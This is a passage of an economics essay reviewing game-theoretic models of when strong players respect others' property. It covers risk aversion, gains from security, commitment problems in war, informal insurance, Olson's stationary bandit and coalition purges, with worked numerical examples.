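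The shift itself may be hidden. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) consider a state that can choose to build up its power, for instance by developing nuclear weapons. The threat of a preventive attack usually deters the state if its rival can see what it is doing. Otherwise, the state may be tempted to try in secret, and the rival may attack on a suspicion that turns out to be false. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

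Powell, reporting a study of civil wars by Fearon, notes that private information is a poor explanation for conflicts that last decades, because after a few years of fighting each side has a good idea of what the other can do. In Fearon's model, the government is usually strong and occasionally weak. When it is weak, the rebels could win permanent independence. To keep them from fighting, the government would have to make concessions over many periods, but it will probably be strong again in the next period and break its promises. The rebels therefore fight while they have the chance. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, also argues that commitment problems can be the main cause of a war or can add to an informational cause.

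The civil-war model poses a problem for Roko's claim because its shifts of power are random, recurring and known to everyone. It differs from the common model in that rebels can secede, and a bad draw of power the next year can't undo secession. In the common model, each seizure gains only one harvest and doesn't affect the next draw of power.

### Seizures that make the winner stronger

Stealing a harvest doesn't change the balance of power, but seizing the granary, the armoury or the high ground may. That kind of seizure raises the thief's own q.

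Suppose a coin toss decides who holds power, but seizing everything has some chance of making the player in the table permanently strong. If it fails, the usual collapse follows. He seizes if the chance of permanent strength is above about 57 percent. A risk-neutral player with no floor and gains from security of 0.5 seizes if it is above a third. Without this chance, both players would comfortably respect property.

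*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) shows that in such cases waste can increase with the weight players give to the future. It also increases with the potential growth of resources, the players' initial resources and the effectiveness of conflict. A simple contest shows why patience can be wasteful when victory strengthens the victor. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the guns, and guns have a constant price. Each side then spends a quarter of what winning is worth to it, or 0.25 for a prize of 1. If winning also brings an advantage worth 1 in the next period, and players give that period a weight of δ, each side spends (1 + δ)/4, or 0.475 when δ is 0.9.

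Fearon finds the same difficulty in disputes over strategic territory. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused and fought the far larger Soviet Union, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. Even a small concession would have weakened their position in every later dispute. Fearon adds that this problem can cause a war only if even the smallest possible transfer would change the military odds abruptly. If the parties can trade land in small enough pieces, they can keep the odds where they are.

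In the extreme case the loser doesn't survive to retaliate, so repeated interaction can't sustain peace. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. More generally, peace isn't self-enforcing if the advantage of striking first is greater than the combined cost of war. If whoever attacks wins 70 percent of the time, each side is 40 percentage points better off attacking than defending, so peace requires that war cost the two sides together at least 40 percent of what is at stake. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to cause a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about this advantage, they didn't treat it as enough reason for war.

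A state that is growing stronger can sometimes remove the danger of attack by giving away some of its new power. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, which in his view gave them less reason to attack it.

Players may also try to hold on to power by force. The common model and the model of Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski both take the chance of losing power as given, so a ruler can only hope for decent treatment afterwards. *Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2015) studies rulers who can influence that chance. Radicals may seize power at random, and under some conditions the rulers respond by repressing even groups less extreme than the radicals they fear.

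## How much risk aversion is enough?

Setting the gains from security, g, to 0 shows how far risk aversion alone can restrain a strong player. Each player then gets a steady 1 per period when property is respected, and still gets either 2 − s or s in a collapse.

### The threshold

Let k be the share of weak periods at which a player would be indifferent between the collapse and the steady 1. Then u(1) = (1−k)·u(2−s) + k·u(s), which gives

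k = [u(2−s) − u(1)] / [u(2−s) − u(s)].

For a risk-neutral player, k is 1/2. It is lower for a risk-averse player, because less weakness is enough to deter him.

Counting today as a strong period, the seizer will be weak for a share δ(1−π) of his discounted time, or δ(1−q)/(1−δ(2q−1)). He holds back if that share is at least k. Solving for δ gives the lowest discount factor at which he does so:

δ* = k / (1 − q + k(2q−1)).

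The seizer starts out strong, so he expects to be weak for less than half of his discounted time. As δ approaches 1, his initial strength matters less and this share approaches one half, provided that q is below 1. A risk-neutral player would need the share to reach one half, which it never does. But any strict risk aversion brings k below 1/2, so some δ below 1 is enough. In this model, Roko's claim therefore holds for any degree of risk aversion, however mild, if the players are patient enough.

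The table shows how patient they must be when the floor is 0.1.

| γ | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.85 |

For a player with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) whose spells of power last ten periods on average (q = 0.9), the logarithms of 1.9, 1 and 0.1 are 0.642, 0 and −2.303. So k is 0.642/2.945, or 0.218, and he is deterred if he expects to be weak more than about 22 percent of the time. The threshold is 0.218/(0.1 + 0.8 × 0.218), or 0.79.

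The commenter on LessWrong asked how risk averse the players must be. If δ is 0.9, γ must be at least 0.18 when power is a coin toss, 0.62 when q is 0.9 and 1.75 when q is 0.99. If δ is 0.99, the three figures fall to about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.58. Very patient players therefore need hardly any risk aversion unless power is very persistent.

### The floor

These figures depend heavily on the floor, which is what a weak player has left. With logarithmic utility and a coin toss for power, δ* is 0.74 for a floor of 0.5, 0.44 for a floor of 0.1, and 0.26 for a floor of 0.01. A player with this utility loses 0.69 units of utility when he falls from 1 to 0.5, and 4.6 units when he falls from 1 to 0.01.

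If γ is 1 or more, the loss grows without limit as the floor shrinks, and δ* falls towards 0. Even a very impatient player would then hold back, because a single period with nothing would be infinitely bad. If γ is 0.5, the loss from having nothing is finite, and δ* never falls below 0.59.

At the other extreme, when the floor is 0.9, the strong player can take little and has little to fear from losing power. Almost everyone is nearly risk neutral over such small stakes, and a player with logarithmic utility needs a δ of 0.95. When risk aversion is the only restraint, anything that protects the weak, such as hidden savings or a friendly country to flee to, also makes seizure more tempting, because today's strong player can expect the same protection when he becomes weak.

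### Two powers and one large gamble

Forethought's example of a deal between the United States and China shows how large the effect of risk aversion can be. Each country holds 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. If both have logarithmic utility and the odds are even, each values this gamble only as much as a certain 100 units (the square root of 10,000 times 1), while a deal could give each of them 5,000.

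Both powers prefer an equal split to the gamble even at uneven odds, as long as each has between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning. Outside that range they can still agree on an unequal split, but there is less to gain. Forethought measures the gain by what remains after each side has received just enough to make it indifferent between settling and gambling. This is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 if one side has a 90 percent chance and 879 if it has a 99 percent chance. The gain tends to shrink if they wait. News can push the odds either way, but a move away from even odds reduces the gain by more than an equal move towards them increases it, so both powers do better by settling early.

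The range from 8 to 92 percent depends on two strong assumptions: that utility is logarithmic and that the loser keeps almost nothing. If γ is 0.5 instead, each power values the gamble at even odds at 2,550 units, and both accept an equal split only when each one's chance of winning is between about 30 and 70 percent. If utility is logarithmic but the loser keeps 1,000 of the 10,000 units, the same gamble is worth 3,000 and the range is about 27 to 73 percent. Risk-neutral powers would value the original gamble at 5,000.5 and narrowly refuse an equal split.

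Like any deal over a one-off gamble, this one needs enforcement once the result is known. Forethought accepts that sanctions and a bad reputation wouldn't matter to a power with a decisive advantage. One of its proposals is to keep the gamble from ever being settled, by having the powers grow in step and retaliate against each other's small breaches. In the common model, this keeps q below 1, so each power always has something to fear.

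This works only if each side can observe the other's strength, no single breach is decisive, and both sides are patient. Forethought points to the arms-control treaties of the Cold War, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable, in effect keeping the floor low. But Forethought worries that a power could build the decisive technology in secret. A deal with an expiry date would not bind anyone for ever, but the powers might race to be stronger by the time it came up for renewal.

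### Insurance without enforcement

Villagers without banks or insurers often help a neighbour whose harvest has failed, though nobody forces them to. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, models two such people. In each period they receive random shares of a fixed amount of food, and each may then give some to the other. Neither can make a binding promise. If one fails to give what the arrangement requires, both stop giving for good. No worse punishment is possible, because each can always live on his own harvest.

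With food totalling 1 per period, both can have a constant half if

u(1/2)/(1−δ) ≥ u(y) + δV,

where y is the largest harvest that either can have and V is the value of a future without giving. When chance gives one person 2 − s and the other s, this is the common model's condition at q = 1/2, with every quantity halved. A villager who defects only keeps what is his, whereas a strong player who defects takes what belongs to someone else. But each gives up a steady income for one that is high today and jumps about afterwards.

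Kocherlakota finds that greater patience and greater risk aversion both make full sharing easier to sustain. In one of his examples, utility is the square root of consumption (γ = 0.5), two people are equally likely to get all the food, and δ is 0.5. Full sharing fails because it is worth 1.41 to the person with the food, while keeping the food is worth 1.50. This is consistent with the result above, since δ is below the threshold of 0.59 for a player with the same γ and no floor.

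People who aren't patient enough for full sharing may still share something. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1996) shows that the best arrangement always leaves them with some risk, whereas sufficiently patient people reach full sharing in the long run. In the common model, with γ at 0.5, a floor of 0.1 and a coin toss for power, a strong player takes everything he can if δ is below about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 0.71, the threat of collapse can limit him to part of it. If δ is 0.6, for example, the players can sustain an arrangement in which the strong player takes about 0.39 of the weak player's 1 unit every period. Risk aversion below the threshold for full sharing can thus support a regular tribute, such as a lord's third of the harvest.

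The table assumes equal holdings. Inequality makes respect harder to sustain, because a poor player risks less by causing a collapse and has more to take. Kocherlakota proves that if any constant division of the food can last, the equal one can. He also proves that, at any level of patience, some unequal division can't last even though both people would prefer it to no sharing. Suppose one player in the common model produces less than the other, but each is equally likely to be strong. With a δ of 0.9 and a floor of 0.1, a logarithmic player holds back if he produces at least 25 percent of total output. If his γ is 0.5, he must produce at least 41 percent.

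Both models also assume that players cannot save. A player who could save some of what he takes today for lean years would need his neighbour's restraint less. γ also measures dislike of any variation in income, even when the player knows exactly when it will come. If he could save, he might care little about a predictable dip but still dislike gambles.

Sometimes only one party is risk averse. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a risk-neutral firm and a risk-averse worker. Either can freely leave the contract and trade at a market wage that varies at random. The best contract that neither ever wants to break smooths the worker's pay. Each market wage has a fixed interval around it, and the contract wage changes only when it is outside the current interval, by just enough to bring it inside. This gives the worker some insurance, but his wage still follows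 large swings in the market.

A similar bargain is possible in the common model between a risk-neutral player and one with logarithmic utility. With a δ of 0.9, a floor of 0.1 and power decided by a coin toss, the risk-neutral player seizes if he gets only 1 per period, but holds back if he gets 1.09. The logarithmic player would much rather pay him 0.09 every period than face a collapse. The payment resembles an insurance premium, but he makes it because the risk-neutral player could take everything, so his property isn't strong in the sense defined earlier.

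Some evidence suggests that real insurance of this kind is incomplete. In village economies, a household's consumption moves with its own income, which it wouldn't do if neighbours pooled all their risks. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, try to explain this by arguing that villagers can't bind themselves to help each other. If that is right, the villages are in the range where the threat of losing help supports some sharing, but less than the villagers would like.

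### When fear favours striking first

In the common model the weak player can't attack, so the strong player has no reason to fear him. If both can attack, risk aversion may push them towards war.

Two players who each have 1 unit meet once. A player who strikes alone ends up with 0.9, less than he started with, and leaves his victim with 0.1. If both strike, each ends up with 0.5. A risk-neutral player strikes if he thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the other will. The threshold falls to 6 percent for a player with logarithmic utility and to 1.4 percent for one with a γ of 2, because more risk-averse players are more afraid of being left with 0.1, and striking lets them avoid it.

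Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, call this motive preemptive, as opposed to the predatory motive of attacking for gain. In their model, weapons always help to keep the peace if both sides have the same information, but may not if the two sides assess their situation differently (see the 2008 working paper of the same name). They study uncertainty about what the other side will do, which can lead to war whatever the players' attitude to risk. But the example suggests that risk aversion strengthens the preemptive motive while weakening the predatory one.

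Which effect is larger depends on how much the players value the future. Suppose the encounter is one period of the common model, a coin toss decides who has power in the collapse, and a player who strikes alone gets 1.9. A risk-neutral player then strikes whatever he expects the other to do. A player with logarithmic utility and a δ of 0.9 holds back unless he thinks the other is more than 81 percent likely to strike, because he would lose all future years of peace by striking a peaceful neighbour. With a δ of 0.5, which is still above the threshold in the table, he strikes once the chance exceeds about 10 percent. So players whose δ is only a little above the threshold can have peace, but a slight suspicion that the other will strike is enough to end it.

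### Who gains from a dislike of risk

Once two rivals have armed, risk aversion gives them a reason to settle. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, proves that two risk-averse rivals would both rather divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning a war than fight one. Both would also accept some other divisions instead of war, and how many depends partly on how risk averse they are. The proof assumes that both sides know the odds. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no formal study of whether further sources of uncertainty would make risk-averse rivals more willing to negotiate.

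Risk aversion also affects how heavily rivals arm and who wins. It gives a player a reason to arm less, because spending on guns lowers what he is sure to have, and a reason to arm more, because it also lowers his chance of losing. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found that the more risk-averse side always has the better chance of winning under limited liability (a cap on how much a loser can lose). Without a cap, either side may have the better chance. Schmidt, Shupp and Walker note that the theoretical effect of risk aversion is ambiguous across many kinds of contest. They also ran an experiment with three contests in which risk-neutral people should behave identically. No mix of risk attitudes could explain how their subjects played as long as the analysis assumed that nobody made mistakes.

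The arms race over guns and butter has such a cap, because the loser ends up with nothing however much he spent. If one player has a γ of 0.5 and the other is risk neutral, the risk-averse player puts 69 percent of his resources into guns and the other puts in 49 percent, so the risk-averse player wins 59 percent of the time. He arms more because spending on guns reduces his payoff only if he wins, when he has plenty and hardly notices the reduction.

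If both players have a γ of 0.5, each spends two thirds on guns, compared with half for two risk-neutral players. The extra spending makes the collapse worse and therefore a stronger deterrent. Each player then respects the other's holdings if δ is at least 0.41, whereas risk-neutral players in the same arms race need a δ of at least two thirds.

Besides affecting whether rivals fight, risk aversion can change the distribution between them, for which Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite Skaperdas's *Conflict and attitudes toward risk* (1991). Hausken's *Risk, production and conflict when utilities are as if certain* (2010) extends that analysis to unequal rivals and to larger populations in which the model determines the fraction of risk seekers. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's basic model, a player's initial resources don't affect his chance of winning if everyone is risk neutral and has some resources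 left over for production. If players are risk averse, the richer one is more likely to win. If winning also makes a player richer, this advantage could raise q, which makes respect for property harder to sustain.

The risk-averse side may lose its advantage when the two sides bargain. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, two people choose the division that maximises the product of their gains in utility from agreeing. If the same two players have 2 units to divide and would get nothing without an agreement, the player with a γ of 0.5 receives a third. He accepts less because he is more afraid of ending up with nothing. If they instead divide the output in proportion to their guns, neither faces any risk, both arm equally, and each receives half. Both shares are below the 59 percent of the output he can expect in a war.

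In *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, Rausser and Simon (2016) say the consensus view is that tougher bargainers are less risk averse. They dispute the basis for this view, which they trace to an exclusive focus on one special point where the relation they study breaks down. If the consensus is right, it matters most when players differ in their attitude to risk. In the bargain above between a risk-neutral and a logarithmic player, the risk-neutral player must receive at least 0.09 per period to hold back. The logarithmic player would pay nearly 0.5 before preferring to seize when strong, and a tougher partner could push him towards that limit.

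## How large must the gains from investment and trade be?

Even players who don't mind risk have something to lose in a collapse if they produce more when their holdings are safe. To isolate the effect of these gains from security, g, suppose that risk aversion and the floor are both 0.

### How much extra output is enough

When a coin toss decides who is strong, a player who respects property gets 1 + g per period. If he seizes instead, he gets 2 + 2g today and an average of 1 per period afterwards. He holds back if

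1 + g ≥ (1−δ)(2+2g) + δ,

which gives the threshold

δ* = (1+g) / (1+2g).

This is below 1 for any g above 0, so, as with risk aversion, even a tiny gain is enough if the players are sufficiently patient. A player with a δ of 0.9 needs a gain of 12.5 percent, and one with a δ of 0.99 needs about 1 percent.

Large gains are of limited help because they also leave more to steal. However large g is, δ* never falls below one half. If security multiplied output a thousandfold, a seizer would in effect double his income for one period and have almost nothing afterwards. A player who gives the present more weight than the whole future would still seize.

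The table shows δ* when power is more persistent.

| g | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.998 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.98 | never |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.91 | never |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the last column, the strong player gets 2 in every period of the collapse, so the threshold becomes

δ* = (1+g) / (2g).

This is below 1 only if g is above 1, so security must more than double output.

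For a risk-neutral player with a δ of 0.9, the gains from investment and trade must be at least 12.5 percent when each side is equally likely to hold power, 45 percent when q is 0.9 and 106 percent when q is 0.99. A more patient player needs much smaller gains unless power is permanent. With a δ of 0.99, the figures for the same three cases are 1, 5 and 34 percent.

A floor makes seizure less tempting here, though it had the opposite effect when risk aversion was the only restraint. In that case, hidden savings made players less afraid of being weak. A risk-neutral player has no special fear of ending up with little, so the floor only reduces what he can take. If g is 0.5 and a coin toss decides who has power, raising the floor from 0 to 0.5 lowers δ* from 0.75 to 0.67.

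Roko's claim requires risk aversion or gains from investment and trade, but real players may have some of each, and together these lower the threshold δ, above which a player holds back, further than either does alone. With a floor of 0.1 and a q of 0.9, a g of 0.5 alone lowers the threshold to 0.875, and logarithmic utility alone lowers it to 0.79. Both together lower it to 0.64.

### Theft as a tax on work

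The common model takes g as given. Muthoo (2002), in *A Model of the Origins of Basic Property Rights*, derives a similar gain from people's willingness to work. In his model, two players, A and B, meet in every period. Each first chooses how long to work, and player i's work produces f_i. Each then sees what the other has made and decides whether to fight for it. If either attacks, player i wins with probability p_i and takes everything the other has produced. Sometimes neither wins, and both keep what they have. Fighting destroys nothing.

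Once the goods exist, player i prefers not to fight if

p_i·f_j ≤ p_j·f_i.

The left side is what he can expect to win from player j, and the right side is what he can expect to lose. But what one player expects to lose is what the other expects to win. So without property rights, one of them gains by attacking unless the two amounts are equal, as they are when the players are identical.

Knowing this, each player decides how much to work. He stops when

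(1−p_j)·f_i′ = v_i′,

where f_i′ is what another hour of work would produce and v_i′ is what an hour of leisure is worth to him. If his property were safe, the factor (1−p_j) would be missing. The danger of theft therefore discourages work just as a tax at the rate p_j would.

Two identical players live in peace, but if one worked longer than the other, he would have more to lose than to win from a fight, and the other would attack him. Muthoo gives this a Hobbesian reading, in which the fear of war determines how much people work even though no war takes place.

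Simpler functions than Muthoo's show the size of the effect. Suppose that L hours of work produce 2√L units and an hour of leisure is always worth one unit. A player whose property is safe works for 1 hour and makes 2 units, which leaves him 1 unit better off than if he had not worked. If each player would win a fight with probability 0.4, each works for only 0.36 hours, makes 1.2 units and is 0.84 units better off. Security raises output by 67 percent but raises the net gain from working by only 19 percent, because players have to work more to produce the extra output. Estimating g from output alone therefore overstates how much players would lose in a collapse.

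Muthoo then asks when a trigger strategy can keep property safe. Let Δ_i be how much better off player i is per period when property is safe. His critical discount factor is

δ_i = 1 − Δ_i / (p_i·[extra output of player j when safe]).

In the example, a player who plans to attack works for only 0.36 hours and has a 40 percent chance of taking the 2 units his trusting neighbour has made. This plan is worth 1.16 to him on average, so he gains 0.16 once and then loses 0.16 in every later period. He refrains from attacking if δ is at least one half. A harsher punishment might restrain less patient players, but Muthoo also derives a limit on δ, 0.2 in this example, below which no punishment can restrain them, even if the victim stopped working and attacked in every period.

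Muthoo assumes, partly for simplicity, that the players are risk neutral, and notes that this makes secure property harder to obtain. His assumption that fighting destroys nothing also makes it harder.

### The strong and the productive

So far both players have wanted property to be safe, and the difficulty has been the temptation to steal. Muthoo stresses that this shared preference depends on the players being similar. If one is strong but unproductive and the other is weak but productive, the strong one may be better off without property rights.

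Suppose A makes half as much as B from the same hours, but would win a fight with probability 0.6, while B would win with probability 0.1. With secure property, A gets 0.25 per period (net of the leisure he gives up) and B gets 1. Without it, A gets 0.68 and B gets 0.21. Their combined payoff is more than a quarter lower without secure property, but A's is higher, so he won't respect B's property however patient he is.

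B can pay A to accept property rights. In an extended version of the model, the players can agree at the start that one will give the other some output every period. Nobody enforces the agreement, and if either player breaks it, both go back to having no property rights. When δ is 0.9, A must receive at least 0.50 per period, and B would pay up to 0.79. If they split the benefits of agreeing equally, B pays 0.61, about 31 percent of his output. In this example, such deals are possible when δ is at least one half.

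Transfers therefore stop the fighting in more cases, and Muthoo counts the result as secure property. But it isn't strong property in the sense defined earlier, since B hands over nearly a third of his harvest because A could otherwise take it. A is in the same position as the lord in the peasant example.

Higher productivity can itself create this conflict. Muthoo finds that a player who becomes more productive is more willing to respect property, but his rival becomes less willing because there is more to take. In the earlier example, two identical players would each win with probability 0.4. If B becomes 20 percent more productive, A's critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.83. If B's output rises by more than a third, A prefers a world without property rights however patient he is. If both players' output grew in the same proportion, the critical discount factor would stay at 0.5,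 so the danger in this example comes from unequal growth.

A stronger player can end up taking less. When A wins 60 percent of fights, he takes an average of 0.48 per period from B. If he won 85 percent, he would take only about 0.26, because B would work very little. For this reason, Muthoo finds that making a strong player stronger may help property become secure, and he mentions the United States as an example of such a player. Making a weak player stronger, however, can undermine property that is already secure.

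### Trade that makes the contest worse

The players in Muthoo's model have nothing to trade. He suggests that secure property might be more likely if each player specialised in one good and bought the other. But Skaperdas and Syropoulos show in *Insecure Property and the Efficiency of Exchange* that the prospect of trade can also give rivals more reason to arm.

In their model, two parties each own their labour and dispute some land. Each first divides his labour between guns and production. They then bargain, since both do better by settling than by fighting, and the more each could expect from a fight, the better the bargain he gets. They may settle only the land dispute and not trade afterwards, or they may divide the land and then trade labour, land or produce until neither can gain any more. If they trade, the bargain covers everything the two will make, so an extra gun brings its owner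 more than it would if they bargained only over the land.

The effect is easiest to see with identical parties. Once they divide the land equally they have no reason to trade, but expecting to trade still makes both arm more heavily. Suppose that all the land is in dispute, that land and labour matter equally in production, and that each party's chance of winning equals his share of the guns. The formulas then imply that each puts about 35 percent of his labour into guns if they will only divide the land, and 45 percent if they expect to trade. The extra arming leaves each about 8 percent worse off.

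Trade can still benefit both parties despite the extra guns. Skaperdas and Syropoulos find this more likely if the parties start with very different resources, if the disputed resource matters a lot in production, and if less of it is insecure. Otherwise at least one party would prefer to rule trade out in advance. But once the parties have armed, both gain from trading, so they need a lasting restriction on trade to limit arming. Skaperdas and Syropoulos see such restrictions in feudal Europe, where land was hard to transfer and manors were almost self-sufficient, and in the mercantilist period, when states shut one another out of their markets largely for security.

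Their model shows that rivals who feel insecure can still trade. It doesn't show that trade weakens a trigger strategy, because it has only one round, which leaves no chance to punish a rival later for arming or seizing. But continued trade matters for the size of g, because gains from trade deter a seizure only to the extent that a collapse would end them. Suppose that g is 0.5 and each player is equally likely to hold power, but that half of the gain survives a collapse because the players keep trading while armed. The threshold then rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

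The model also bears on Roko's remark that property rights have tended to be stronger in larger and more advanced societies. Skaperdas and Syropoulos point out that Britain, which for centuries led in removing barriers to internal trade, also developed the most secure property rights. If insecurity makes trade too costly, secure property would lead to more trade, and the same correlation would appear even if trade did nothing to make property secure.

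### The bandit who settles down

In the common model, any theft causes a full collapse, so a strong player takes everything or nothing. But a ruler who takes a regular, predictable share may not cause any collapse.

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, came to this idea through Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily but also suppressed bandits, and most of the people he taxed apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson explains that a thief who robs the same people every year does better if they have a reason to produce. Such a thief therefore takes only part of their income, keeps other thieves out and forbids anyone to kill or maim them. He also pays for roads and courts if they raise his revenue by more than they cost.

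Such a ruler understands the gains from security and takes as large a share of them as he can. A farmer like Muthoo's, taxed at a rate t, produces 2(1−t) units, so the ruler collects 2t(1−t). This is highest at a rate of 50 percent, when the farmer produces 1 unit instead of 2 and pays half of it. At 100 percent, the farmer would stop working and the ruler would collect nothing. The gains from security therefore give the ruler a reason to limit the tax, but not to abolish it.

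The ruler couldn't credibly promise to take nothing. Suppose the farmer stops working for good if the ruler ever breaks his word and seizes a whole harvest. The ruler then keeps his promise only if the tax rate t is at least 1 − δ, where δ is his discount factor. If δ is 0.9, the farmer has no reason to believe a promise to tax less than 10 percent, because the ruler would rather seize one harvest than collect such a small share forever.

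Olson argues that a ruler who thinks only of the next year will confiscate any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, and will also default on his debts and print money. Since no court can overrule an autocrat, his promises are never entirely credible, even if he means them. Olson says there has never been a long line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property and contracts. If large gains from security were enough to produce strong property rights, such lines of rulers should be common.

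People who live under such a ruler can't easily repair the damage by governing themselves. In *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, Azfar and McGuire (2001) consider a ruler who lets a region elect its own government, which can tax residents to pay for public goods. They prove that a government devoted to its residents would not do so, because the ruler's tax is already so high that any further tax would cost residents more in lost income than they would gain from the public goods.

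### When respect beats taxation

A ruler who also earns income in the market has a reason to tax less than one who lives only on taxes. Olson gives an example in which the tax rate that brings in the most revenue is one third. At that rate, collecting another dollar in tax reduces national income by three dollars. An autocrat who lives only on taxes receives a third of national income, so he loses a dollar of revenue for the dollar he gains. A ruling majority that also earns a third of national income in the market would lose a second dollar, from its own earnings, so it chooses a lower rate.

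In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) prove that a ruling majority with a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing to itself and provides an ideal level of public goods. As Azfar and McGuire put it, such a group treats the powerless as well as it treats itself. For example, if national income falls by one percent for each percentage point of tax, rulers who earn nothing in the market tax at 50 percent, those who earn a third of all income tax at 25 percent, and those who earn half or more don't tax for their own benefit at all.

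This is the closest the theory comes to strong property rights that rest on gains alone, since it requires no threat and no turnover of power. But it counts lost income as a complete loss, although people who work less have more leisure. When taxes are low, the last hour of work is worth only slightly more than the leisure given up for it, so a small tax does little harm, and even rulers who earn most of the income may want one. A more serious weakness is that everyone in the model pays the same tax rate, so the rulers can't tax others without taxing themselves.

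If a ruler can single out the weak, only trade with the weak restrains him. Suppose each unit a weak farmer produces also brings the ruler a profit of b through trade. The ruler then does best with a tax rate of (1−b)/2. A profit of 0.4 per unit lowers the rate from 50 to 30 percent. The rate reaches zero only if b is 1, so the ruler must earn as much from trading with the farmer as the farmer produces, which is far more than merely gaining something from trade. In Salib and Goldstein's argument for peace through exchange, each side has a reason to keep the other alive and working, but a strong side could do so and still tax the other heavily.

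Turnover gives the strong a different reason to hold back, because today's ruler may be taxed tomorrow. Suppose a coin toss decides each period which of two equally productive farmers can tax the other at 50 percent. Each then averages 0.875 per period, counting the value of leisure, compared with 1 if neither ever taxed, so both would prefer a world without such taxes. The threat of taxation may not be enough to sustain that world, though, because taxation is a much milder punishment than plunder. If a seizure leads to a free-for-all in which the weak farmer loses everything and stops working, a risk-neutral farmer holds back once δ reaches 0.80. If it leads only to orderly taxation, δ must be at least 0.94.

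This is a problem for the argument from gains. When the gains from security are larger, the players have more reason to settle for taxation after a seizure, because taxation preserves some of those gains. They therefore have less to fear from seizing in the first place.

Olson argues that rulers come to accept limits because of a balance of power. If no group can subdue the others, and their members live too close together to split the country into small dictatorships, each leader's best option may be to share power. Olson uses this to explain the English settlement of 1689. No side had won a lasting victory in the civil wars, and the leading groups then accepted a parliament that included them all, along with independent judges and a bill of rights to protect them from one another. In terms of the common model, none of them could count on a high q.

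Where power is lopsided and lasting, an owner's safety depends on how much would be lost without him. Consider an orchard that yields 10 a year under its owner's care. With a δ of 0.9, the harvests are worth 100, and a ruler who takes half of each gets 50. If the trees would yield only 3 a year without the owner, seizing them would give the ruler 30, so he leaves the owner in place and taxes him. But if the owner merely holds the deed and the trees would yield 10 without him, the ruler doubles his income by taking them. Only the risk that other orchard owners would see this and stop planting might deter him.

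## Whose property is protected when many players can form coalitions?

Most of the models so far have only two players, so a victim has nobody to turn to. With three or more, some players can join forces to rob the rest, and others can join forces to stop them. A player considering joining a robbery has to think about who will be robbed once the current victim has nothing left. Roko warned of this danger in the reply about the "same trick".

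### When a purge stops

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) models a ruling group whose members can purge one another. Each member has some power, such as soldiers. Any coalition with more than half of the group's total power can eliminate the other members, who permanently lose everything. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each member wants as few partners as possible, as long as he survives.

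Suppose three members have 3, 4 and 5 soldiers. Any two can eliminate the third. But if the members with 3 and 4 soldiers eliminate the one with 5, the member with 4 can then eliminate the one with 3. In every pair, the weaker partner would be eliminated next, so he refuses to take part, and all three survive.

If a member with 10 soldiers joins the original three, those three eliminate him at once, since they have 12 soldiers between them. They can do this safely because they know that none of them will be eliminated next. His strength doesn't help him, because nobody dares to ally with someone who could overpower any one or two partners.

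In this model, purges continue until the remaining members are safe from one another, and small differences between groups can change how many remain. If all members are almost equally strong, the stable groups have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on. A group of seven therefore stays together, while a group of six shrinks to three. Real dictators face a similar danger. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) list the breakdown of a regime's support coalition and palace coups among the internal threats to its rule.

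### Equals who guard one another

In *Political Economy of Redistribution*, Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2017) study players who use votes to take one another's property. The players hold a fixed number of identical, indivisible units, and each unit gives its holder an income of 1 per period. In each period the players can propose new divisions. A proposal passes if enough players vote for it and no veto player votes against it. A veto player could be a council whose consent the law requires, or someone with a gun. The new division becomes the status quo for the next period, when the players can change it again.

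Diermeier and colleagues assume that players are patient. With 10 units, the discount factor must exceed about 0.92, which is high enough that a player would rather keep one unit forever than have all ten for a single period. A player who is indifferent to a proposal votes for it, because the proposer can add a tiny bribe.

In their main example, players 1 to 4 hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and player 5 holds nothing, written (1,2,3,4;0). Player 5 is the only veto player, makes all the proposals, and needs three of the five votes, including his own. If the players voted only once, he would take everything from players 3 and 4. Players 1 and 2 would lose nothing and would vote with him, and the result would be (1,2,0,0;7).

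But in the next vote, players 3 and 4 would have nothing left to lose, so player 5 could use their votes to take everything from players 1 and 2 and end up with all ten units. Players 1 and 2 foresee this and reject the original proposal, even though it wouldn't take anything from them.

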